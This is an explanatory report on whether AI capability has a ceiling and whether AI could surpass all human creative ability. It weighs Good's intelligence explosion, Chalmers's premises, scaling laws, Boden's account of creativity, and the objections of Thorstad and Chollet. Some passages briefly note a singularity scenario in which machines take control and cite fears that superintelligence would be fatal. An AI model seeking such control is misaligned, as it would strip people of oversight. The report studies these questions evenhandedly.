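# Whether AI Capability Has a Ceiling, and Whether It Would Exceed All Human Creative Ability

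## What is being claimed, and the ideas needed to judge it

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from many examples and produces new text, images, sound or computer code of the same kind. It has improved quickly since the early 2020s, and people disagree about how far it will improve. Some expect AI to eventually exceed every human at every kind of intellectual and creative work. Others expect progress to level off, or argue that software trained on human work cannot be more original than the best of the people who made that work.

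The everyday case for continued growth is that AI systems keep getting better, so a system that equals one artist or scientist will be followed by one that equals them all, and then by one that surpasses them all. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made a version of this argument to graduating students in Toronto in June 2025. In the extracts that Shimabukuro (2025) published, Sutskever predicts that AI will one day do everything people can do, because "the brain is a biological computer" and a digital computer should be able to do the same things. The Decoder, a technology news site, remarked that he relied more on intuition than on technical detail.

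People who dislike the prospect make the argument too. The illustrator Steven Zapata made *The End of Art* (2022), a video essay against image generators. He had heard that the way they work would keep them from improving much further, but he found this hard to believe because they had already improved on earlier versions. He also expected them to become as good at telling stories as at making pictures.

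These two reasons support less than they seem to. If Sutskever is right about brains, a machine can in principle do what brains do, but that doesn't show it could do more. Zapata points to AI's past improvement, which suggests that AI will keep improving but doesn't show by how much.

### Four claims in one argument

The everyday argument contains four claims, and a person can accept some while rejecting others:

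1. AI ability can grow without any limit.
2. There may be a limit, but it is not near the human level.
3. AI will in fact pass the human level.
4. All this holds for creative work as well as for calculation.

"The human level" is a loose term. On most tasks, human ability ranges widely, from an ordinary person to the best living performer, and a machine can pass the bottom of that range long before the top. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. In this report, passing the human level means reaching AI+.

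Chess shows that ability can have a limit well above the human level. The game has a finite number of positions, so there is a best possible way to play it. Yet the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and later programs are much stronger. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, no machine can do better than an attentive child, who can already play perfectly.

Chalmers argues that current physics rules out indefinite growth in intelligence, but that human processing is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind. Good's conclusion could hold without unlimited growth, as long as the limit is far above the human level.

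The answer may also vary from one field to another. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said his strong instinct was that there is "no ceiling below the level of humans". He guessed that there is a lot of room above that level in biology, where whole university departments study the immune system and each member understands only a tiny part of it. He saw much less room in speech recognition, because a listener can only hear a recording so clearly, and thought that settling conflicts between people might be similar. He said all of this was instinct, and he expected that people would find out only by building the systems.

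That AI could surpass people does not mean that it will. Chalmers qualifies his own forecast with "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of desire to go on, or active prevention. Money or data could also run out. Some people still give dates. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The argument also assumes, as Chalmers states openly, that intelligence is one thing that systems can have more or less of. This is harmless for chess, where players have ratings, but it is much less clear that a single scale exists for poetry or theoretical physics. The claim about creative work depends heavily on such a scale.

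### A ceiling and a plateau

A ceiling is a level of ability that a system or method cannot exceed, regardless of time or effort. A plateau is a period in which measured progress slows or stops, whether or not a ceiling is the cause. Observers can see a plateau on a chart but have to infer a ceiling, usually from an explanation of why the system works as it does.

Psychologists encountered this problem in people long before it came up in AI. A typist or game player who stops improving may have reached a true limit, or may be using a method that can't take them any further. Gray and Lindstedt (2017), in *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps*, reanalysed two classic studies of individual performers and found plateaus and dips that ended in leaps. They interpreted the dips as periods when a person temporarily did worse while inventing and testing new methods, and the leaps as the points when a new method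 began to work.

Amodei describes something similar in AI, where training runs at times seemed to level off because of numerical instability, a fault in how the calculations behaved, and progress resumed once engineers fixed it. He also allows that models could one day stop improving for a reason nobody understands.

Steady progress also doesn't prove that there is no ceiling. Propeller aircraft got faster for decades, but they were approaching a limit, because a propeller loses efficiency as its blade tips near the speed of sound. Jet engines then took aircraft past that limit. Similarly, a ceiling on today's generative models, if there is one, would not by itself be a ceiling on AI.

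### How a generative model is made

A language model begins as a large network of adjustable numbers. Training software gives the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or part of a word, compares the prediction with what came next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely. It repeats this over trillions of words. Researchers track progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Image generators learn from pictures paired with descriptions. Zapata's example is LAION-5B, a catalogue of five billion links to images, with accompanying text.

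Predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge. In Amodei's account, a tiny network learns that a sentence needs a verb and a noun, but chooses them badly. A somewhat larger one writes sensible sentences that don't form a coherent paragraph. Still larger ones capture rarer and more complex patterns. Nobody has fully explained why this progression is so smooth. Amodei suggests that the patterns in language trail off gradually from common to rare, but he calls this explanation "pure speculation".

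In practice, developers enlarge the network, the data and the training time together. Amodei compares them to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, which stops when any one of them runs out. He first noticed the effect in speech recognition in late 2014. In 2020 he and his colleagues documented the same regular pattern, called a "scaling law", in language and then in images, video and mathematics. Early language models trained on one to eight graphics chips, but by the time of the interview companies were using tens of thousands.

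After this first stage, the model is also trained by reward. It attempts a problem many times, something checks the results, and the software strengthens whatever led to the good ones. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed building a "child machine" and teaching it partly with signals that made it repeat whatever came shortly before a reward and avoid whatever came shortly before a punishment. He noted that a pupil taught only this way receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so the teacher also needs a way to convey more (Turing, 1950). Present-day models get that additional information by learning to predict from examples.

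Reward matters for the question of a ceiling because it does not depend on human examples. AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, went from no ability at the board game Go to above the human level by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. A computer can check the result of a game, but there is no such check for a novel, so someone has to decide what earns the reward. The balance between the two kinds of training has been shifting. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of the International AI Safety Report, improvements increasingly come from refinements made after the initial training.

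### What counts as creative

The standard definition of creativity in psychology has two parts, originality and effectiveness. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines it similarly in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), as the ability to generate ideas that are both novel and valuable. These requirements exclude a random string of letters, which has no value, and a correct multiplication table, which isn't new. In an article for IAI, a philosophy website, Boden adds that creative ideas are surprising.

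There is wide agreement on the wording of the definition, but not on how to measure creativity. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, call turning the definition into a score methodologically challenging. This is partly because "valuable" covers so much; Boden's examples include interesting, useful, beautiful, simple and richly complex. In 2023 Runco published an update to the definition to account for what he calls AI's "artificial creativity".

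"Novel" has two senses as well. An idea may be new to the person who has it, even if others had it before, or it may be new in history. A schoolgirl who works out for herself why the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles has been creative in the personal sense. Exceeding all human creative ability would take a great many good ideas that are new in history.

Boden distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea:

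- Combination joins familiar ideas that nobody had put together. William Harvey described the heart as a pump.
- Exploration works within an accepted style and finds out what its rules permit. David Cope's programs, for instance, generated music of a type that long-dead composers wrote. Most of what professional artists and scientists do is of this kind, in Boden's judgement, and even Mozart spent most of his time at it.
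- Transformation changes a rule of the style, so that ideas become possible that were impossible before. Chemists took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene is a ring, which opened up a new branch of chemistry.

Boden concedes that the border between exploring a style and changing it is not sharp, because any small change to the rules permits something new. Someone therefore has to judge whether the change was fundamental.

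In 2009 Boden thought combination was the hardest kind of creativity for a computer. A program could combine stored concepts endlessly, but it could not tell which combinations were worth having, because it lacked the knowledge that any adult has. Her example was Macbeth's line about sleep that "knits up the ravelled sleeve of care", which is apt only to a reader who knows that knitting can mend a torn garment and that sleep eases a worried mind. Training on trillions of words has since given models a very large store of such associations, so this part of her case is weaker now, though choosing well among combinations is a separate ability.

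Psychologists also grade creativity by the size of the achievement. ASCD's *Fundamentals of Creativity* describes the Four C model, which James Kaufman and Ronald Beghetto published in 2009. Its lowest level, "mini-c", is a personal insight, such as a second-grade pupil's new idea for solving a mathematics problem. "Little-c" is everyday creativity, such as a school class combining a historical event with local histories gathered from older residents. "Pro-C" is the work of experts, such as the teachers who pioneered the flipped classroom, where pupils take the lesson at home and practise in school. "Big-C" is legendary work, like Maria Montessori's in education.

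A statement that AI "matches human creativity" could refer to any of these levels. Matching most people on an everyday task is a little-c result and doesn't show whether AI can reach Big-C. People are also slow to recognise Big-C work. Boden recalls that Vincent van Gogh sold one painting in his lifetime, and that colleagues reviled Ignaz Semmelweis for saying that doctors should wash their hands. If a machine produced such work, the first people to see it might well fail to recognise its importance.

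### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

Doubts about machine originality are older than electronic computers. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical computer. In *Notes by the Translator*, she suggested that the engine might compose elaborate music if the relations between pitched sounds could be put into a form it could work on. But in a later note, which the booklet *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints, she warned against exaggerated ideas of its powers. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to perform.

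Turing thought that Lovelace had described the evidence she had, which gave her no reason to expect more. He answered the stronger claim, that a machine can never do anything really new, by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught. He also rejected the claim that a machine can never take people by surprise. Machines often surprised him, he said, because he did not work out in advance everything that followed from his instructions. He argued that it is a mistake to assume someone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

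The reply about surprise is weaker than the others. Turing admitted that many of his surprises came from his own hurried calculations, and such a surprise need not contain a valuable idea. He made a better suggestion later in the paper, where he compared minds to an atomic pile. He said most minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea put into them produces on average less than one new idea. A few are supercritical, and in these one idea leads to a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, but did not claim to have shown that it could.

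Programs have since outdone their makers, which counts against the idea that a program can't be more capable than its programmer. Arthur Samuel's draughts program learned to beat him in the 1950s. Boden reports that the artist Harold Cohen called himself a first-class colourist and AARON, his painting program, a world-class one. With generative models, also, nobody specifies the particular sentence or picture produced. Engineers write the training procedure, and training sets the network's numerical parameters.

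Present-day critics have therefore moved the objection from the orders to the examples: a model, they say, can only rearrange what people put into it. David Cropley, an engineering professor in Australia, has gone as far as proposing a mathematical cap on its creativity, somewhere between the amateur and the professional, according to Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?*

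## The case that progress continues past the human level

The main argument that machines will surpass people predates generative models and does not depend on how they work. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to 1951, when Turing wrote that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The best-known version came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking.

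Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which fairly describes present-day AI, and he declined to guess what principles its successors would use. His forecast that the machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, was less accurate.

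Good's argument begins with a machine that has already passed the human level, so people who cite it to show that AI will pass that level, as many do, need a separate reason to think machines will get there. He defines the machine as one that surpasses people in every intellectual activity, so a machine that only calculates well would not qualify. Good wrote that machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, while people had the advantage "in imagination".

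### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers tried to supply that reason in 2010. He divided the argument into three premises, which climb from average human intelligence (AI) to beyond the best person (AI+) and then far beyond (AI++):

- Equivalence: there will be AI.
- Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+.
- Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++.

He allowed centuries for AI to reach human level and decades for each later step. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

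Chalmers's main support for equivalence is a more careful version of Sutskever's remark about the brain. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour, and that the result would be AI. He judges intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument does not depend on whether the emulation is conscious. Some philosophers and scientists, including Roger Penrose, have argued that no ordinary computer can do what a human mind does. Chalmers replies that if brains use some special physical process, engineers could build machines that use it too.

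Chalmers also argued that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck. Even then, people would find themselves on a planet where it had evolved, because nobody would exist elsewhere to ask the question. In his reply to critics, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly for this reason.

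The extension premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. The reasoning has three steps:

1. If there is AI, it will come from an extendible method.
2. People will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending it will produce AI+.

The definition guarantees the last two steps, so the premise stands or falls with step 1.

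Some methods, such as biological reproduction, clearly fail the test. Reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody can get cleverer children just by reproducing better. Brain emulation may fail too, because better scans and finer simulations would improve an emulation only until it behaved like the original brain. Chalmers thinks emulation could still help indirectly, because researchers could run the copies faster, modify them, or learn from them how thinking works.

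Unlike brain emulation, machine learning does not aim to copy a brain. If a learning procedure produces a human-level system, engineers can improve the procedure or run it for longer, and Chalmers sees no reason why the improvement should stop there. He groups ordinary programming and artificial evolution with machine learning.

Large language models came after Chalmers's paper, and they only partly fit either side of his distinction. Developers do extend them much as he described, with larger networks, more data and better algorithms. But pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, and a model that did this perfectly might be partly an exact copy of those people, as an emulation is of a brain. The likeness is incomplete, since predicting the text of thousands of specialists takes more knowledge than any one of them has. Training by reward avoids the problem because it can reward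 results that no person has achieved, as it did with AlphaGo Zero. Chalmers's step is therefore safest where training can reward results directly.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that "small finite extendibility is enough", because the method only has to get from AI to AI+, and more intelligent systems would then find new methods. By his definitions, though, this small extension has to cover the range from an average person's intelligence to that of the most intelligent person.

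Amplification is Good's argument set out as a chain in which each system designs a successor that is better by at least a fixed amount. It relies on the "proportionality thesis" that gains in intelligence bring matching gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Many critics of the intelligence explosion dispute this thesis. But AI+ is already past the human level, so someone can reject the explosion and still expect machines to surpass people.

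### Why the brain is unlikely to be the maximum

The extension premise would fail if human intelligence were about as high as intelligence can go. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects reasons to doubt that it is in *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022). The brain evolved under constraints that engineers don't face. Energy was scarce for an animal that had to find its own food, and childbirth limited the size of the head. A computer can fill a warehouse and draw power from the grid.

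AI Impacts also repeats a hardware comparison from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014):

| | Brain | Machine | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | At most hundreds of times a second | 2 billion times a second | 10 million |
| Signal speed | Hundreds of metres a second | 300 million metres a second (light) | 1 million |

Computers also don't tire after a few hours or decay after a few decades, and people can copy and edit their contents much more easily than those of a brain.

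A transistor switches billions of times a second, while even a fast neuron fires only about a hundred times a second. This ten-million-fold ratio exaggerates the machine's advantage, because a transistor does far less with each switch than a neuron does with each spike. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to forbid the development of superintelligence because they expect it to succeed and to be fatal, try to allow for this difference in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They suppose that a machine needs 1,000 switching operations in sequence to do the work of a single spike, which still leaves the machine 10,000 times faster. They present this as an illustration of what physics allows and do not claim to know how many operations a faithful simulation of a neuron would take.

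These figures are about speed, which Chalmers treats as separate from intelligence. At 10,000 times human speed, a machine could do 10,000 years of one person's thinking in a year. That would help enormously with a long calculation or a search through possible drugs. It is less clear that extra time would turn an average novelist into a great one. Good had also estimated that computers would gain a million-fold advantage in pulse speed, but concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably still have to be "ultraparallel", doing a vast number of things at once as the brain does.

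Speed can make up for much of what a system lacks in quality of thought. Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. He says that even if its individual thoughts were no better than theirs, it would be many levels beyond any person.

AI Impacts lists exceptions, including noughts and crosses. People already get most of the possible value from choosing lunch from a menu, making a booking or writing down a phone number, so a machine could be faster or cheaper but not much better. Machines can be much better than people at Go, and AI Impacts thinks the same is true of many other tasks, though it says it has not seen a careful accounting. Creative work doesn't fit clearly into either group. Proving a famous conjecture would clearly improve on what people have done, but nobody knows how much better than *Middlemarch*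 a novel could be, or whether readers could tell.

### The walls that AI has already passed

Mustafa Suleyman (2026) argues more practically, from experience, that sceptics "keep predicting walls" and keep being wrong. He runs Microsoft's AI division and so has a commercial interest in the answer. In his essay *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (MIT Technology Review, April 2026), he uses figures on computing to answer sceptics who point to slower progress in chips, a shortage of data and limits on energy.

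He writes that the largest training runs have grown by a factor of a trillion since he began working on AI in 2010, from about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations to more than 10²⁶. He calls this growth in training data, but the figures measure computation. Nvidia's chips became more than seven times faster between 2020 and 2026. Faster memory keeps those chips supplied with data, and better connections let more than 100,000 of them work together. A training job that took 167 minutes on eight chips in 2020 now takes less than four minutes on equivalent modern hardware.

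Software has improved as well. Suleyman cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. He expects effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by software efficiency, to grow roughly another 1,000-fold by the end of 2028. This is roughly consistent with his other numbers. The computation used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year, and halving the requirement every eight months makes software about 2.8 times as efficient each year. Together, these increase effective compute about 14-fold a year, which would reach 1,000-fold in a little over two and a half years.

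These numbers all measure inputs to AI. They show that builders have kept finding more computing power, contrary to any expectation that the supply would have run out by now. They don't show how much ability each increase adds, and a thousandfold increase in computing power may not bring anything close to a thousandfold increase in ability. Nevertheless, Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, reported in December that Suleyman expects models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest.

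Yudkowsky and Soares respond more directly to worries about the supply of data, power and money in *But won't we run out of data*, from If Anyone Builds It. People learn from far less data than present models do, so a mind can in principle get by with less. If data runs short, they expect a delay until researchers invent methods that use it better. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so general intelligence doesn't inherently need a power station. They also point out that research funding dried up in the "AI winters" of the 1970s to 1990s because public funders lost patience with poor results. Today the money is mostly private, and ChatGPT earned $3.7 billion in 2024.

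The human example shows that a machine could reach the human level with modest data and power. It does not show how much of either a machine would need to go further, or how soon engineers could match an efficiency that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to develop. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that AI techniques could still hit "some sort of wall" before superintelligence.

In *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares list obstacles that AI has already overcome. Computers struggled for decades to tell a picture of a cat from a picture of a car, until a network called AlexNet greatly improved image recognition in 2012. The methods that had won at chess did not work well for Go, but in 2016 AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible moves and beat the champion Lee Sedol. Early chatbots could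 barely hold a conversation, but by 2020 GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write plausible news stories. In July 2025 they named long-term memory and consistent planning as the current weak points, and predicted that researchers would deal with those and move on to the next obstacle.

In each of these cases, progress resumed with a new method or a new kind of network. The record is therefore good evidence about AI research as a whole, but much weaker evidence that any particular method has no ceiling. The cases are also all successes, chosen in hindsight. In Chalmers's less flattering history of the field, pioneers of one method after another made optimistic predictions, and periods of disappointment followed.

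The sceptics' record is also less simple than Suleyman suggests. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022, and Fortune (2025) carried his restatement of it. He argued in part that the measures that improved with scale had not captured what mattered, so further gains on those measures don't refute this. Results on harder tests contradicted other reports of a slowdown. *Is AI hitting a wall or moving faster than ever?* describes a period when the media were reporting a slowdown even though, in about a year, models had gone from barely beating chance to outscoring experts on PhD-level science questions. Most users saw little of this progress because they don't do graduate-level science.

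### What would have to be true for people to be at the limit

Chalmers accepts that his extension premise could fail. Human intelligence might be the highest possible. It might be a local peak, with no easy path from minds like ours to better ones, even if better ones exist. Or people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. He finds none of these very plausible but does not claim to have refuted them.

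Human intelligence could be the highest possible only if evolution had found the best possible design and more room, energy and speed could not improve it. Even McDermott, who doubts that AI++ is possible, thought it would be surprising if the least intelligence that can sustain a civilisation were also the most that can exist. A commenter on the online essay *How Smart Are Humans?* goes further, arguing that people are probably close to the minimum intelligence needed to take over the world, because they would have done so much earlier if they had been clever enough.

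The essay itself makes a subtler case, which it labels as speculation. People usually infer from the gap between humans and other animals that intelligence has a wide range, but language may explain much of that gap, because it lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned. If humans are only about one and a half times as intelligent as other primates, and language accounts for most of the remaining difference, then acquiring language was a single jump that AI could not repeat for a similar gain. If the brain's methods of learning and planning are also close to the most efficient possible, better algorithms would add little, and further progress would depend on more memory, data and computing.

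Commenters objected that mathematics and programming are very recent in evolutionary terms, so it would be odd if evolution had already made people nearly perfect at them. The same could be said of novels and symphonies. Commenters also argued that language is a slow way to share knowledge, and that machines could copy what they have learned directly. One said that a paper in *Nature* described the advantages of ReLU, a simple mathematical function now common in neural networks, in 2000, and that the field ignored them for about a decade. The essay's author replied that any system with limited computing power has to skim most of what it reads, so even an excellent AI would miss things that look obvious in hindsight.

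Even in this scenario, the author expects AI to become quite a bit more intelligent than people and to keep its advantages in speed, memory and copying. The author predicts "AI geniuses, but not AI gods". If this is right, AI capability has a ceiling fairly close above the human range, but machines still pass the human level.

A local peak is harder to rule out. The existence of geniuses, whose brains have much the same design as everyone else's, may not show that intelligence is easy to increase further. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* suggests that differences in intelligence between people may come largely from harmful mutations, so a genius may have a brain with fewer faults rather than a better design. Removing the remaining faults would then bring a brain only to the limit of its design. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* raises the related possibility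 that neurons impose a physical limit on how intelligent any animal can become.

Even if no small change to the human brain would make it more intelligent, that limit would apply to machines only if they had to start from the same design. Chalmers adds that intelligence can vary in an enormous number of ways, so it would be unusual for every small change to reduce it. Designers can also try a very different design that looks promising, whereas evolution mostly has to proceed by small changes.

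Good's argument needs evidence about how people make machines, because its logic alone doesn't show that people can build anything cleverer than themselves. Chalmers reports a parody of the argument, suggested by a teacher in a Berkeley audience. If we taught a "superteacher" to teach better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train still better teachers, because teaching teachers is part of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The conclusion sounds wrong because no simple extension of teacher training seems likely to produce the superteacher, and because pupils' brains can only take in so much. For machines, programs that beat their programmers at draughts, chess and Go provide some of the evidence Good's argument needs, but only for narrow skills.

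### How far the argument reaches

The best-supported claim is that any limit on AI capability is not near the human level. This requires only that AI can exceed the best people to some degree, and the differences between brains and machines give several independent reasons to expect that it can.

Unlimited growth would need much more. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay in which Yudkowsky supposes that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and that AI systems do the work. The first doubling takes two years, but the systems then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule this out. His own argument does not require unlimited growth, and Yudkowsky no longer endorses the date he drew from this calculation.

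Whether AI will pass the human level depends partly on whether people can build such a system and choose to. AI Impacts points out that some physically possible things can't be made on purpose. For example, nobody could deliberately reproduce the exact pattern of water in Niagara Falls at a given moment. Intelligence doesn't seem to need such precision, and existing AI already does many of the things that brains do. AI Impacts therefore thinks that people could build superhuman AI and would have a strong incentive to, since it could be worth at least as much as the world's labour market. It is relatively uncertain about the incentive, because legal or social drawbacks could outweigh the profit.

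The claim about creative work gets the least support. AI Impacts calls a set of AI systems superhuman if together they match people on virtually all tasks and greatly surpass them on some. AI systems could meet that definition without writing better poetry than the best poets. Chalmers shows that his argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. He can start with one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and then ask which other abilities rise with it. Whether creative ability would is an open question. He adds that a system can build another system with an ability it lacks itself, so one that programs brilliantly but has no taste might still build one that writes brilliant novels. But it would need some way to tell which of the systems it built wrote better novels.

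## The case that progress flattens out

In arguing for an intelligence explosion, Good assumed that each gain in machine ability makes a further gain possible. Many sceptics accept that AI could match or even exceed human ability, but they expect diminishing returns, where each further unit of effort brings a smaller gain than the last.

The philosopher David Thorstad sets out this view in detail in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that machines will learn to improve their own general intelligence, that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, and that this will end in a break in human history, after which machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people are in control. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come meaningfully close to human intelligence. His conclusion would still hold if AI overtook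 the best human scientists and then improved slowly for a century, so he is not arguing that AI cannot pass the human level.

Thorstad uses arithmetic to show how much growth the hypothesis requires. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold if it grew by 2% a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. Many advocates assume even faster, hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising and intelligence becomes infinite at a definite date. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

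Forecasters have been misled by growth of this kind before. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model extended the trend to an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites shows the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Readers have disputed whether the growth needs to last. In the comments on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, one reader suggested that a few days of explosive growth would be enough. A reply compared a short burst to population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. Another comment placed the break earlier, when people stop being the smartest agents in the world. That definition requires only that AI pass the human level, which Thorstad's argument does not rule out.

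### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that growth would be fast and sustained:

1. It is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find.
3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
4. Resources and the laws of physics get in the way.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

He calls the claim "extraordinary" in the sense that it starts with a low probability, so a few suggestive considerations are not enough to make it credible. A commenter on *Summary* questions that starting point, because some analyses of economic history find that growth has been roughly hyperbolic over the very long run, and if so, continued hyperbolic growth would not be extraordinary. The commenter concedes that a pattern in the economy doesn't by itself imply one in intelligence.

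To explain why ideas become harder to find, Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch because they live in the shallows and bite at anything. Those that remain are warier and swim deeper. He gives three examples:

- In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s it led to less than one.
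- Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Each dollar therefore bought little more than half as much yield growth as before.
- Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold.

AI researchers would have some advantages over human ones, because people take longer and longer to learn what is already known in their field and a machine can hold far more knowledge. But Thorstad argues that research slows mainly because the remaining ideas are harder to find, rather than because of researchers' own limits, so AI researchers would face the same problem. He adds that diminishing returns might not matter much for a small advance beyond present knowledge, but they matter for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, because a small loss at each step compounds.

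The chip example is weaker evidence for a plateau than it seems, because progress can continue despite falling research productivity if effort rises to match. Productivity fell eighteen-fold, but the industry put in about eighteen times as much effort, and chips kept improving throughout those years at the pace known as Moore's law, a doubling of capacity about every two years. Human effort can't rise like that forever, since there are only so many engineers and so much money, but the effort supplied by software that does research might, because people can copy the software.

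### Bottlenecks and slow returns

Speeding up most parts of an algorithm may not help much. If engineers eliminate nine hours of a ten-hour job, the last hour remains, so the job runs only ten times as fast. Thorstad expects the same of AI research as a whole. It still depends on mining materials, building factories and generating power, and nobody can quickly make all of that thousands of times faster.

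Chips also illustrate his point about physics. Packing in more transistors makes a chip harder to cool, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms wide. Engineers may find a way around each obstacle, so Thorstad doesn't conclude that progress must stop, but he expects growth to slow while they look.

His last reason is that performance improves much more slowly than computing power grows. He cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly over time. He also points out that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent,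 which few people would say.

Part of this result depends on the choice of scale. In the Elo ratings used for chess and Go, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one and an 800-point lead about a hundred to one, so a rating that rises linearly means odds that rise exponentially. Chalmers recognised the general problem. He wrote that if intelligence grows explosively on one measure, there is almost certainly another, such as a logarithmic one, on which it doesn't. He asks for a measure that fits people's ordinary sense of intelligence. Anyone who predicts a machine a thousand times more intelligent than a person still has to meet Thorstad's challenge and explain what the number means.

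### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, the creator of Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, responded with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes the essay and answers it point by point.

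Chollet argues that intelligence depends on its situation. A brain works with a body, an upbringing and a culture. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned one language with a few thousand words and never learned to read. Children who grow up in the wild, he says, never acquire human language. He concludes that people's surroundings, not their brains, now limit what they can do, so improving the brain alone would achieve little, like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. As evidence, he points out that people with extraordinarily high IQs don't take over the world or solve most of its great problems.

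He also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method of solving problems beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence doesn't exist. MIRI replies that the real world has patterns, so not every possible problem arises in it. Its example is a simple rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of being heads, which is 5/6 after four heads in a row. The rule would be no better than guessing if every sequence of flips were equally likely, but with a biased coin its predictions soon approach the true odds, whatever they are. A person can also notice that a coin alternates between heads and tails, which the rule can't. The person's method is therefore more general in any world with such patterns, and a machine's could be more general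 still.

MIRI asks why the argument about gifted people wouldn't also show that humans can't outdo chimpanzees, even though humans have walked on the Moon and no chimpanzee has built a rocket.

MIRI relies heavily on the example of AlphaGo Zero, which needed only three days of self-play to overtake centuries of human knowledge of Go. The example is a good reply to the claim that no single system can outdo a civilisation. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can simulate the game completely. Self-play can't show whether a drug is safe or whether readers will love a novel. Chollet's point is stronger for that kind of work, where even a more intelligent system has to wait for trial results or readers' reactions.

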